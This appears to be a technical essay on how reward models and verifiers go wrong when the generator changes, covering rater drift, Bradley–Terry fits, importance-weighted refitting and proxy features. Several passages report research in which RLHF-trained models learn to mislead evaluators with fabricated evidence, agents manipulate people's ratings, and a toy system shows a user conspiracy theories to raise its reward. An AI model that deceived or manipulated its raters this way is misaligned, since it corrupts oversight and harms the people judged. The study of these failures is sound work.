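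*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that people refined and added criteria after looking at outputs, but it raises the question of whether their standards had really changed or they were reacting to the particular examples on the screen. If they were reacting to the examples, the next batch could shift the criteria again. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), however, experts who used a chatbot directly made no major structural changes to their criteria. They had already reviewed its outputs while drawing up those criteria, so perhaps most of the drift comes early and a round of practice grading would deal with much of it.

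Practice also changes raters in ways that are hard to tell from noise. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence, then relabelled the same items after a long period of annotation. They had become faster, but their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect (0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts). The researchers note that perfect agreement would have left no room for the annotators to improve. A changed label may therefore be a mistake or a correction.

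Developers sometimes change the standard on purpose. The method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds grading criteria during training as the model's outputs reveal new weaknesses. One added criterion penalises answers that list too many things, which a model might do to collect points under a rubric that rewards coverage. An answer that scored well under the original rubric can score worse under the new one, which is a deliberate concept shift. Freezing the criteria would have preserved invariance but left the loophole open.

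### Whether the raters themselves change

A generator can also change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by giving the person a "cognitive state" θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgments. The reward for an action depends on θ, which the AI system's actions can change.

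In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates the same action at 100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each taken at the time of the action, will show him conspiracy theories whenever more than two steps remain, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. The same output gets opposite labels before and after Bob sees the material, and the model being judged caused the change.

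Freezing Bob's original ratings may not solve the problem. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collected them, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he would otherwise have lost interest.

These examples are deliberately simple, and the experimental evidence for such changes is more limited. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to an AI system daily for 28 days and said before and afterwards whether they would rather discuss personal matters with an AI or a human. After adjusting for initial preference, those randomly assigned to personal conversations had about three times the odds of choosing the AI at the end as those assigned to impersonal ones. Because the assignment was random, the conversations probably caused the difference. But the question was about whom to talk to, and that answer could change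 without affecting which of two outputs a person prefers.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) comes closer to showing a change in labels. Participants rated the options in a decision before and after talking to an AI agent. After talking to agents built to manipulate them, they rated the best option lower and harmful options higher. A generator can therefore change people's ratings within a single conversation, though the study doesn't show how much ordinary models do so.

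Some stated preferences seem to last. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92% of 530 people agreed that their description of how an AI model should behave, written about 22 months earlier, still represented their preferences. But they saw the old description before answering, which may have made them more likely to agree. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts and found that 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, so people might also accept an old statement they would no longer write. Someone can also keep the same general principles while changing their mind about particular answers.

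People's tastes change anyway, so estimating how much of a change the generator caused requires a comparison. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline system, then limiting both the total distance and the size of any single step. In the 28-day experiment, the group assigned to impersonal conversations served as a rough baseline. For a product already in wide use, a developer may have no such group, and different baselines will give different estimates of the generator's effect.

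### Approval as evidence of correctness

Raters' approval can also become worse evidence that an output is correct even when their standard stays the same. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied tasks with right answers so they could compare people's verdicts with the truth.

Wen and colleagues trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. The question-answering experiment used two different reward models. Then 35 people recruited online judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They assessed outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The table gives the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, for questions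 the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward from chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. Wen and colleagues conclude that the training weakened people's ability to evaluate, but the evaluators may not have changed. They were the same people with the same time limits, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the later outputs and wrote slightly more tests. The training had changed the outputs, so that wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing fabricated evidence, and wrong programs passed the simple tests people tended to write.

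A fixed standard can produce a jump of this size. Suppose evaluators approve 20% of answers with an obvious mistake and 70% of answers with a well-hidden one, whichever model wrote them. If the old model's wrong answers are 60% obvious and 40% well hidden, the false approval rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40%. If the newer model's are 10% obvious and 90% well hidden, the rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 70% = 65%.

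In this example, the change of generator is a covariate shift whether Y means approval or correctness. Reweighting the old approvals would not reveal the extra mistakes, just as reweighting final-answer labels would not reveal bad reasoning. Criteria drift requires new approvals under the current standard, but here new approvals from the same evaluators would repeat the same mistakes. The developer needs better evidence about correctness, such as more thorough tests or more time for each judgment.

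These 2024 results come from models with about 7 billion parameters, and later work has questioned what caused them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never saw the passages at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and a strong incentive to sound convincing. When they fixed these problems, used a newer model and had it reason step by step, accuracy in the general-reward setting rose from 49% to 72%. The original training had left it at about 50%.

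That is strong evidence against treating the original numbers as typical of RLHF. It matters less for the narrower point that people approved more of the wrong outputs, even if the training that produced them was artificial. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, and they criticized how the misleading outputs came about.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other forms of misleading language became more frequent in a simulated marketplace. The paper measures misleading language rather than approvals of wrong answers, but its results suggest that, outside the setup that Chandna and colleagues criticised, satisfaction can rise while honesty declines.

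New information can also change a preference judgment. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated answers from their own conversations with language models, then rated them again an average of about 44 hours later. Some had run the code or cooked the recipe in the meantime and revised their ratings because of how it turned out. They may have wanted the same thing both times, such as code that worked, but their second ratings were better informed. A developer who mixes immediate and delayed ratings is therefore mixing two labelling rules.

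### Adding the rater, context and time to the input

Counting who rates, what they know and when they judge as part of the input would restore the invariance, as adding the date did for the European Union question. This helps only if someone has recorded those facts. In the medical example, suppose 100 experts and 100 lay raters judged the answer, and 20 of the experts and 80 of the lay raters approved it. To estimate approval under a mix of one expert to nine lay raters, the developer gives each expert a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each lay rater a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The estimate is (20 × 0.2 + 80 × 1.8)/200 = 74%, which is correct. Without a record of who was an expert, the developer knows only that 100 of the 200 raters approved, and cannot get from that to 74% by reweighting outputs.

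According to *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024), methods that give each output a distribution of values, averaged over the hidden context, don't capture the fact that a rater's context stays the same from one judgment to the next. Such a method can show that two answers each divide the raters evenly, but not whether the same people like both, so it can't predict what a new mix of raters will think.

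Some missing facts are easy to add to the input X. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), judges sometimes disagreed about two pieces of code because one was considering average running time and another the worst case. The problem statement could specify which one matters. Criteria drift is much harder to handle this way, because the input would have to include every output the grader had already seen. A person's cognitive state is harder still to include, since nobody can observe it directly.

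Carroll and colleagues note that even adding θ to the state would not settle which version of a person the system should serve. Once the input includes Bob's state, both of his ratings correctly describe what he wanted at the time, but a developer still has to decide which one to train on. The medical answer raises a milder form of the same issue. Its approval rate is 50% among one mix of raters and 74% among another, and no amount of data will show which mix the verifier should represent.

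### Experts grading written proofs

Grading proofs written in ordinary mathematical language falls between checking arithmetic and judging taste. Once everyone agrees on the definitions and on which results a proof may assume, the text determines whether each step follows. But a person usually assigns the label, and must also decide how much detail the proof needs and how serious a gap is.

How often graders agree depends heavily on what they are judging. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, several people independently graded answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairs of judgments. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. When they rated overall progress from 0 to 3, their scores were identical in 56.2% of cases and within one point of each other in 89.6%.

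Agreement between graders varies just as widely in other studies. Two experts who graded 65 undergraduate proofs for *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) gave the same mark only 32.3% of the time. Graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) agreed on 86.67% of grades for solution quality. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because a finer scale gives graders more ways to differ and the proofs varied in difficulty. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges only had to call each proof correct or incorrect, and they marked fewer than 3% of their judgments as uncertain. That figure measures confidence rather than agreement, since two judges can both be confident and still disagree.

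The disagreements have different causes, which affect invariance differently. In *IMProofBench*, a second grader sometimes rejected a proof because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed. This is a factual mistake, and the proof was valid whether or not the grader knew the theorem. If a newer generator cites obscure theorems more often, graders will reject more valid proofs even though their standard hasn't changed. This is the opposite error to the false approvals that Wen and colleagues measured. Whether an omitted step is a "major" or a "minor" error is more like a preference. A new team of graders could draw that line elsewhere and change the marks of old proofs.

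Marking schemes leave less room for this second kind of disagreement. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts graded 48 solutions from 0 to 7 using the official scheme and a reference solution, then discussed their differences and agreed on one mark for each. The final marks are probably more accurate than either expert's initial marks. But training a verifier only on the final marks leaves out the experts' initial disagreements, and a different pair using the same scheme might have agreed on different marks.

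## Why a fitted reward depends on which outputs were compared

Suppose the raters, their instructions and their standards all stay the same, so the chance that a rater prefers one given output to another never changes. A reward model trained on their choices can still rank the two outputs differently when the generator changes, because it has to turn judgments about pairs into a single score for each output.

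### One score per output

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output y a score r(y), and the chance that a rater prefers y to another output z depends only on the difference between their scores:

```
P(y ≻ z) = σ( r(y) − r(z) ),   where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))
```

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one output over another is 50% when their scores are equal, 73% when the first leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

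*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that a full table of preferences among n outputs has n(n−1)/2 free numbers, while Bradley–Terry has n−1. For 100 outputs, that is 4,950 against 99. Bradley–Terry needs fewer numbers because some preferences determine others. If A beats B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and B beats C 90% of the time (odds of 9), the odds multiply under the model, so A has to beat C about 93% of the time (odds of 13.5).

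Real raters may not behave this way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the model by assuming that each output has one true utility, which annotators misjudge by random amounts that follow a particular distribution. Raters who want different things violate that assumption, even if each is perfectly consistent.

### An example with three outputs

Suppose raters rank three outputs from best to worst, and 60% give the order A, B, C while 40% give B, C, A. The table compares their preferences with the best Bradley–Terry fit when the generator produces all three outputs equally often.

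| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. No scores could match all three rows, because if B always beats C and A usually beats B, then under the model A must always beat C. The best fit ranks B above A, the reverse of the majority vote.

B comes first because it always beats C. B's win rates add up to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, A's to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and C's to 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. If the generator stops producing C, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A wins it by 0.6 to 0.4. A's fitted score is then 0.41 above B's, even though no rater has changed their mind about any pair.

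C doesn't have to disappear completely. Let a, b and c be the shares of the three outputs, and count a comparison between two copies of the same output as half a win. The gap between the average win rates of B and A is then:

```
B − A = (0.4a + 0.5b + c) − (0.5a + 0.6b + 0.6c)

      = 0.4c − 0.1(a + b)

      = 0.5c − 0.1                     ← because a + b = 1 − c
```

B leads when C makes up more than 20% of the outputs, and A leads when it makes up less.

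Changing which outputs are compared is pure covariate shift if the input X is the pair. But the score takes a single output as input. The chance that an output wins, given only that output, is an average over its opponents, so it changes when the opponents change. The opponent is missing from the input here, as the date was in the European Union question.

Neither ranking is obviously right. A beats each of the others head to head, but 40% of raters put it last, while nobody puts B last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes ranking by average win rate as favouring broadly acceptable outputs over those backed by a narrower majority, and reports the standard criticism that it rewards blandness. A developer might reasonably want either ranking, but in the example the choice between them depends on how often the generator happens to write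 C.

Even paraphrases can change which answer ranks first. A leads when the ten candidate answers include one version of C, but B leads when they include three paraphrases of C. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that adding a near-duplicate can change which output the standard method ranks first.

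### The Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by their average win rate. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs in the same order when raters differ in ways that aren't included in the model's inputs.

The proof is short. Let D(z) be the share of outputs that are z. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) can't improve the result, which requires:

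```
Σ_z D(z) · σ( r(y) − r(z) )  =  Σ_z D(z) · P(y ≻ z)
```

The left side is the average win rate the model predicts for y, and the right side is y's actual average win rate. The fitted model matches every output's average, even if its predicted win rate for every pair is wrong. In the table, A's predicted rates of 42% and 78% average 60%, the same as its true rates of 60% and 60%. Since the left side rises with r(y), the output with the higher average win rate must have the higher score.

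The original theorem assumes that the developer picks pairs uniformly at random, has unlimited data and can give each output any score. Halpern and colleagues present a version for any distribution D, provided both outputs in a pair come independently from D and a best fit with finite scores exists. This version is relevant when the generator changes, because D is then the generator's own distribution.

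Real training meets these conditions only roughly. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that if some pairs are never compared, the Borda and Bradley–Terry rankings may differ even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. The number of votes per pair also matters. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison, presumably because that evaluator's vote is then the whole majority, even though most raters may disagree with it.

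Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ranks outputs by how many head-to-head contests they win. A would then rank first no matter how common C was. But the method treats a 51% majority like a unanimous one, and if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the ranking would again depend on the mix of outputs.

The Borda order can also differ from the order of raters' average utilities. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives an example with three options whose average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. In each pair, the majority prefers the option with the higher average, yet the fitted reward ranks the second option first. The two orders agree if raters' hidden differences act like independent noise of the same kind on every option.

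### When the mix doesn't matter

If Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce every pairwise preference exactly, the two sides of the equation match for each pair, so the mix of outputs doesn't affect the fit. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) states that when the scores cannot match the true preferences, the best fit depends explicitly on the policy that produced the outputs.

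The ranking of two outputs also doesn't depend on which outputs were compared if one does better than the other against every opponent. A and B do not meet this condition, because A beats B when the two are compared directly but does worse than B against C.

Checkable correctness passes this test. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over an incorrect one 90% of the time and choose at random when both are correct or both are incorrect. Against a correct opponent, a correct answer wins 50% of the time and an incorrect answer wins 10%. Against an incorrect opponent, they win 90% and 50% of the time. The gap is 40 points either way, so correct answers have the higher win rate whatever share of the generator's answers is correct. Occasional mistakes about a shared standard are not enough to cause the problem in the three-output example, which requires raters who disagree about what is good.

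Where the ranking does depend on the mix of outputs, a tiny lead can have large effects. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that as developers relax the penalty for moving away from the original model, RLHF puts all of the policy's probability on the Borda winner. With C at 21% of outputs, B's average win rate is half a percentage point above A's, but a heavily optimised policy would produce B almost every time. It would also stop producing C, even though B ranked first only because of C's share of the compared outputs.

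### Misspecification

The example is a case of misspecification, meaning that no model in the class being fitted matches the truth. Ackermann and colleagues show why this makes a reward model depend on the generator. The best straight line through a curve depends on which part of the curve the data cover. Similarly, when a reward model can't match human preferences everywhere, the best fit depends on which outputs were compared.

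Let L_old(θ) and L_new(θ) be the average losses of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs from the old and new policies. Let θ_old and θ_new be the parameters that minimise each loss. By definition:

L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new)

A model that matched human preferences exactly would minimise both losses, so the two sides would be equal. Otherwise θ_old will usually be worse on the new policy's outputs. Collecting more labels on the old policy's outputs doesn't help, because it only brings the fit closer to θ_old. Ackermann and colleagues offer this as an explanation of overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising during training while people's ratings of the outputs stagnate or fall.

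A reward model can be misspecified because its network is too limited or because no single score could express the preferences. A larger network helps only with the first problem. In the three-output example, each output already had its own score, but the fit still failed.

### Where the preference probability cancels

The proposed remedy, off-policy corrected reward modelling, refits the reward model to the old comparisons with importance weights. For a prompt s, a preferred response y and a rejected response z, the weight is:

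```
      P(s) · π_new(y|s) · π_new(z|s) · P(y ≻ z | s)
w  =  ---------------------------------------------
      P(s) · π_old(y|s) · π_old(z|s) · P(y ≻ z | s)

      π_new(y|s) · π_new(z|s)
   =  -----------------------
      π_old(y|s) · π_old(z|s)
```

P(s) cancels because the prompts haven't changed. P(y ≻ z | s) cancels only under the invariance assumption that raters would still choose y over z with the same probability. Suppose the share of raters who prefer A to B had fallen from 60% to 40%. Each record of A beating B would need an extra factor of 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and each record of B beating A would need an extra factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The policies' probabilities would not reflect this change.

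When the assumption holds, the correction works without any new labels. Say the old generator wrote A, B and C equally often, and the new one writes them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time. Comparisons between A and B get a weight of 1.35 × 1.35 = 1.82, and comparisons of either with C get 1.35 × 0.3 = 0.41. A's average win rate is now 55.5% and B's is 50.5%, so the refitted model puts A first. The scores still depend on the generator, so the developer has to refit them whenever it changes.

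For long responses, the raw weights are unusable. If a new policy makes every token 10% more likely, a pair of 106-token responses gets a weight of about 600 million. Ackermann and colleagues therefore compare the new policy with a mixture of 90% old and 10% new, which caps the ratio at 10, and then raise the result to the power 0.001. No weight can then exceed about 1.002, while a pair that has become a million times less likely still gets about 0.99. These steps remove most of the correction, at least for pairs whose probability hasn't changed astronomically.

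### The experiments

Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units, using the raw weights. The original reward model became inaccurate as the policy moved, and standard training stalled. Refitting restored the reward model's accuracy near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to the best possible.

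They then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and to answer short chatbot requests. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human raters, both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. The comparison methods were:

- PPO, standard reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model (the 6.9B model used a variant called GRPO)
- DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs
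- WPO, which weights DPO's examples by their probability under the current policy
- RLP-SPG, which retrains the reward model on new outputs with synthetic labels

The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference responses.

| Task and model | DPO | WPO | PPO | RLP-SPG | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
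| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 72.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | – | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | – | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 60.8 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

With two corrections, the method beat every alternative in all six settings. The gains were large for summaries and small for the chatbot. Only the first row averages several training runs. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and verdicts instead, the win rate on summaries was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with two corrections.

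The evidence that the importance weights produced these gains is much weaker. The method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, by moving the reference to the latest policy after each round. In a single-run comparison, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the new penalty scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 68.6% with one correction and 71.7% with two. The new penalty alone accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained with one correction, and the remaining 1.1 points are smaller than the usual variation between runs. Flattening the weights less, which makes them matter more, didn't reliably improve the results.

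The main experiments also leave out the kind of disagreement in the three-output example. The preferred response in each pair was always the one the gold model scored higher, so a single score could in principle have ordered every pair correctly. Any misspecification came from the smaller reward model's limits. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method works when raters want different things.

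### Comparing pairs directly

A developer could avoid the single score by using a preference model, which takes the prompt and both outputs and predicts which output a random person would prefer. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* and argue that, unlike a reward model, a preference model is essentially unaffected by the distribution of its training data. In the example, it would learn preference rates of 60%, 60% and 100% whether C was common or rare.

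A pairwise model addresses the problem of the single score well, but it must be flexible enough to represent every pair and have enough data on each kind. A less flexible model will fit the pairs it saw most often at the expense of the others. Like a reward model, a pairwise model needs overlap and raters whose preferences stay the same.

Selection also takes more computation without a score. Scoring 100 candidates takes 100 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. The developer then needs a rule for choosing an output from those comparisons. Averaging each output's win rate over the generator's outputs would give the Borda count again, which depends on the mix.

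Munos and colleagues instead look for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-output example, that policy always produces A, because A beats both B and C 60% of the time. C's share no longer affects the result, but the 40% of raters who put A last always get A instead of the compromise, B.

Sometimes no single output beats all the others. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, the equilibrium is to produce each output a third of the time. Munos and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the mixture reflects the variety of people's preferences and shifts gradually as the balance of opinion changes. But the shift isn't always gradual. In the example with 60% and 40%, the equilibrium would jump from always producing A to always producing B as soon as the larger group fell below half.

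A random mixture may suit a chatbot answering questions of taste, but it is awkward for a verifier that has to return one answer to a maths problem. Verifiers also often have to judge whether an output is valid, which pairwise comparison doesn't measure, since one of two invalid proofs can win the comparison easily.

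## How a proxy feature turns covariate shift into concept shift

A reward model that scores one output at a time does not take the competing outputs as input, so its scores depend on which outputs the raters compared. A verifier that judges correctness can develop a similar dependence if it ignores part of the output, even without any comparisons.

Suppose a verifier receives the full text of a maths solution, but its score depends only on whether the layout is neat. Neatness is a proxy feature because it correlates with correctness in the training data but doesn't determine it. Let Z = φ(X) be the verifier's representation, the part of the input X that it uses, which here is either "neat" or "messy". The verifier has to give all neat solutions the same score, so the most it can learn about them is what share are correct.

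### The averaging formula

That share is an average over the solutions in the group. For generator k, where 0 is the old one and 1 is the new one:

```
P_k(Y=1 | Z=z) = Σ P_k(X=x | Z=z) · P(Y=1 | X=x)

                 (summing over every x with φ(x) = z)
```

P(Y=1|X=x) has no subscript because a given solution has the same chance of being correct whichever generator wrote it. But P_k(X=x|Z=z), the mix of solutions with Z=z, depends on the generator. A new generator can therefore change P(Y|Z) while P(Y|X) stays the same for every solution. The earlier averages over raters and missing facts had the same form, but in those cases X didn't include the rater or the facts. Here X contains everything that determines correctness, and the verifier uses only part of it.

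The table shows 100 solutions from each generator. The newer generator writes almost all of its solutions neatly and gets more right overall, 58 compared with 55 for the older one.

| Kind of solution | Old generator | New generator | Weight on full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neat and correct | 45 | 57 | 1.27 |
| Neat and wrong | 5 | 38 | 7.6 |
| Messy and correct | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Messy and wrong | 40 | 4 | 0.1 |

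The old generator produced 50 neat solutions, of which 45 (90%) are correct. The new generator produced 95 neat solutions, of which 57 (60%) are correct. For both generators, 20% of the messy solutions are correct.

A developer who applied the old rates to the new mix of neat and messy solutions would expect 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% = 86.5% of the solutions to be correct, but only 58% are. If the verifier accepts neat solutions and rejects messy ones, its verdicts are right 85% of the time on the old generator's solutions. The developer would expect this accuracy to rise to 89.5% on the new generator's solutions, but it falls to 61%.

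Importance weighting fixes this only if the weights use enough of the input. By neatness alone, neat solutions get a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and messy ones get 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. For weights on the full input, suppose for simplicity that the new generator makes every solution in a row of the table more or less common by the same factor. The two estimates of the share correct are:

```
Weights on neatness:     (45 × 1.9  + 10 × 0.1) / 100 = 86.5%

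Weights on full input:   (45 × 1.27 + 10 × 0.1) / 100 = 58%
```

Weighting by neatness gives the same wrong answer as before. It corrects for how many solutions are neat but not for which neat solutions the new generator produces. The full weights need no new labels either, but they are much noisier, because the five neat mistakes in the old data account for 38% of the total weight.

### When the rule for Z stays fixed

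Let w(x) = P₁(x)/P₀(x) be the full weight and g(x) = P(Y=1|X=x) the chance that a solution is correct. Rewriting the averaging formula with these gives the exact size of the change:

```
P₁(Y=1 | z) = E₀[ w·g | z ] / E₀[ w | z ]

P₁(Y=1 | z) − P₀(Y=1 | z) = Cov₀( w, g | z ) / E₀[ w | z ]
```

The covariance is over the old generator's solutions within one group. It is negative when the solutions that become more common are mostly wrong. Among neat solutions, the covariance is −0.57 and the average weight is 1.9, so the chance of being correct changes by −0.57/1.9 = −0.3, from 90% to 60%. Every messy solution has a weight of 0.1, so the covariance is zero and their chance of being correct stays at 20%.

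Either of two conditions makes the covariance zero in every group.

- **Z is sufficient for the label.** All inputs with the same Z then have the same chance of being correct. An average of equal numbers doesn't depend on the mix.
- **The weight depends only on Z.** The new generator then makes every solution in a group more or less common by the same factor, so the mix within the group stays the same.

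To prove that the mix stays the same in the latter case, write w(x) = h(z) for every x in group z:

```
P₁(x | z) = P₀(x)·h(z) / Σ P₀(x′)·h(z)

          = P₀(x) / Σ P₀(x′) = P₀(x | z)
```

A lemma by Tasche gives a general version that also covers continuous inputs.

Unlike sufficiency, which concerns the verifier and the task, the condition on the weights concerns the two generators. The weights depend only on neatness if, for example, the new generator is the old one with half its messy solutions deleted at random. A retrained model is unlikely to satisfy this condition. If its developer trained it to format everything well, the neat group would gain many wrong solutions that the old model would have formatted messily.

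The covariance can also be zero by chance. The new generator might use more algebra in its neat solutions, which would change the weights within the group. If neat algebraic solutions were correct as often as other neat ones, P(Y|Z) would stay the same. So an unchanged rate for one pair of generators does not show that a representation is sufficient.

### Which representations are safe for every generator

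When covariate shift holds for the full input, P(Y|Z) stays the same under every new distribution that meets the overlap condition if and only if Z is sufficient under the old distribution (Tasche's Theorem 1).

Sufficiency protects the rule because outputs with the same Z all have the same chance of being correct, so their average stays the same however often the generator writes each one. The proof of the converse uses a new generator that writes only a chosen set of the old generator's outputs, in their old proportions. Such a generator always satisfies overlap. If two kinds of output share the same Z but differ in their chance of being correct, a generator that writes only one kind will change P(Y|Z). In the example, a generator that wrote only the five neat mistakes would reduce the share of neat solutions that are correct from 90% to zero.

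The condition is very hard to meet when correctness is checkable. Each input is correct with probability 0 or 1, so Z is sufficient only if each group contains only correct outputs or only incorrect ones. (Tasche's setup excludes inputs that determine the label, but the same argument works for them.) If even the best classifier based on Z misjudges some of the old generator's outputs, some other generator with overlap would change what Z implies about correctness.

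This is a worst case over all generators, and a developer usually cares about only a few. Tasche notes that an insufficient representation can still keep the invariance for particular new distributions. The drop in correctness can also be small. Suppose 99% of the outputs a verifier accepts are correct. If the new generator multiplies the ratio of accepted mistakes to accepted correct outputs by ten, the correct share falls to 99/(99 + 10), or about 91%. That may be acceptable for a chatbot but not for a program that controls medical equipment.

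The theorem corrects an earlier, stricter claim. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives the same averaging formula but states that equality holds for general distributions only if φ is invertible, meaning that one could reconstruct the whole input from Z. That condition would rule out practically every verifier, since a single score cannot preserve the text of a solution. Tasche points out that invertibility implies sufficiency, but that sufficiency alone is enough. For example, if correctness means having the right final answer, a representation that records only whether the final answer is right is sufficient, even though it discards nearly the entire solution.

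The two results are easier to reconcile if they assume different things about the labelling rule. If φ maps two different inputs to the same Z, some possible labelling rule would label them differently. A representation must therefore be invertible to be safe for every possible task. A verifier has only one task, so its representation only has to keep the information that matters for that task.

Tasche also shows that simplifying a sufficient number can make it insufficient. In his example, a single number X has a bell-shaped distribution centred on 1.5 for the positive class and on 0 for the negative class, and 30% of the old cases are positive. The new distribution of X is centred on 2.5, and P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose X is a verifier's internal score and the positive class is correct solutions. If a developer reduces the score to accept or reject, splitting it where the two classes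 are equally likely, the old rates imply that 63% of the new solutions are correct, but the true figure is 76%. The estimate is too low here because the accepted new solutions tend to lie further above the threshold than the accepted old ones did. Tasche finds that the estimate is wrong wherever he puts the threshold.

Label shift, where the distribution of outputs within the correct and incorrect groups stays the same, doesn't have this weakness. If correct solutions look the same as before, the same share of them will be neat. This allows a standard correction that uses only a verifier's verdicts, but the correction can fail when the generator changes. In the neatness example, the old generator wrote 82% of its correct solutions and 11% of its wrong ones neatly. For 95% of all solutions to be neat at those rates, 119% of them would have to be correct. That is impossible, so the label shift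 assumption is false here. In a less extreme example, the correction could have produced a wrong but believable number.

### Latent concept shift

The split that Federici and colleagues make between covariate and concept shift can show how much of a shift a representation turns into a change of rule. Let T record which generator wrote an output, and let I stand for mutual information (how much one thing reveals about another, in bits):

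```
I(X,Y ; T)  =  I(X ; T)  +  I(Y ; T | X)
 total         covariate     concept
 shift         shift         shift
```

I(Y;T|X) is zero if P(Y|X) is the same for both generators, because the label then gives no information about the generator beyond what the input gives. Replacing X with Z gives I(Y;T|Z), which Federici and colleagues call "latent concept shift".

The table applies this to the neatness example, with both generators equally weighted. The figures are rounded.

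| What the verifier uses | Covariate part (bits) | Concept part (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full input | 0.263 | 0 | 0.263 |
| Neatness | 0.205 | 0.057 | 0.263 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The total is the same whether the verifier sees the full input or only neatness, because neatness and correctness together identify a row of the original table, and the generators differ only in how common each row is. Using only neatness moves 0.057 bits from the covariate part to the concept part. Both calculations use the same two generators and the same 200 solutions, so the same change is pure covariate shift for a verifier that sees the full input and partly concept shift for one that sees only neatness.

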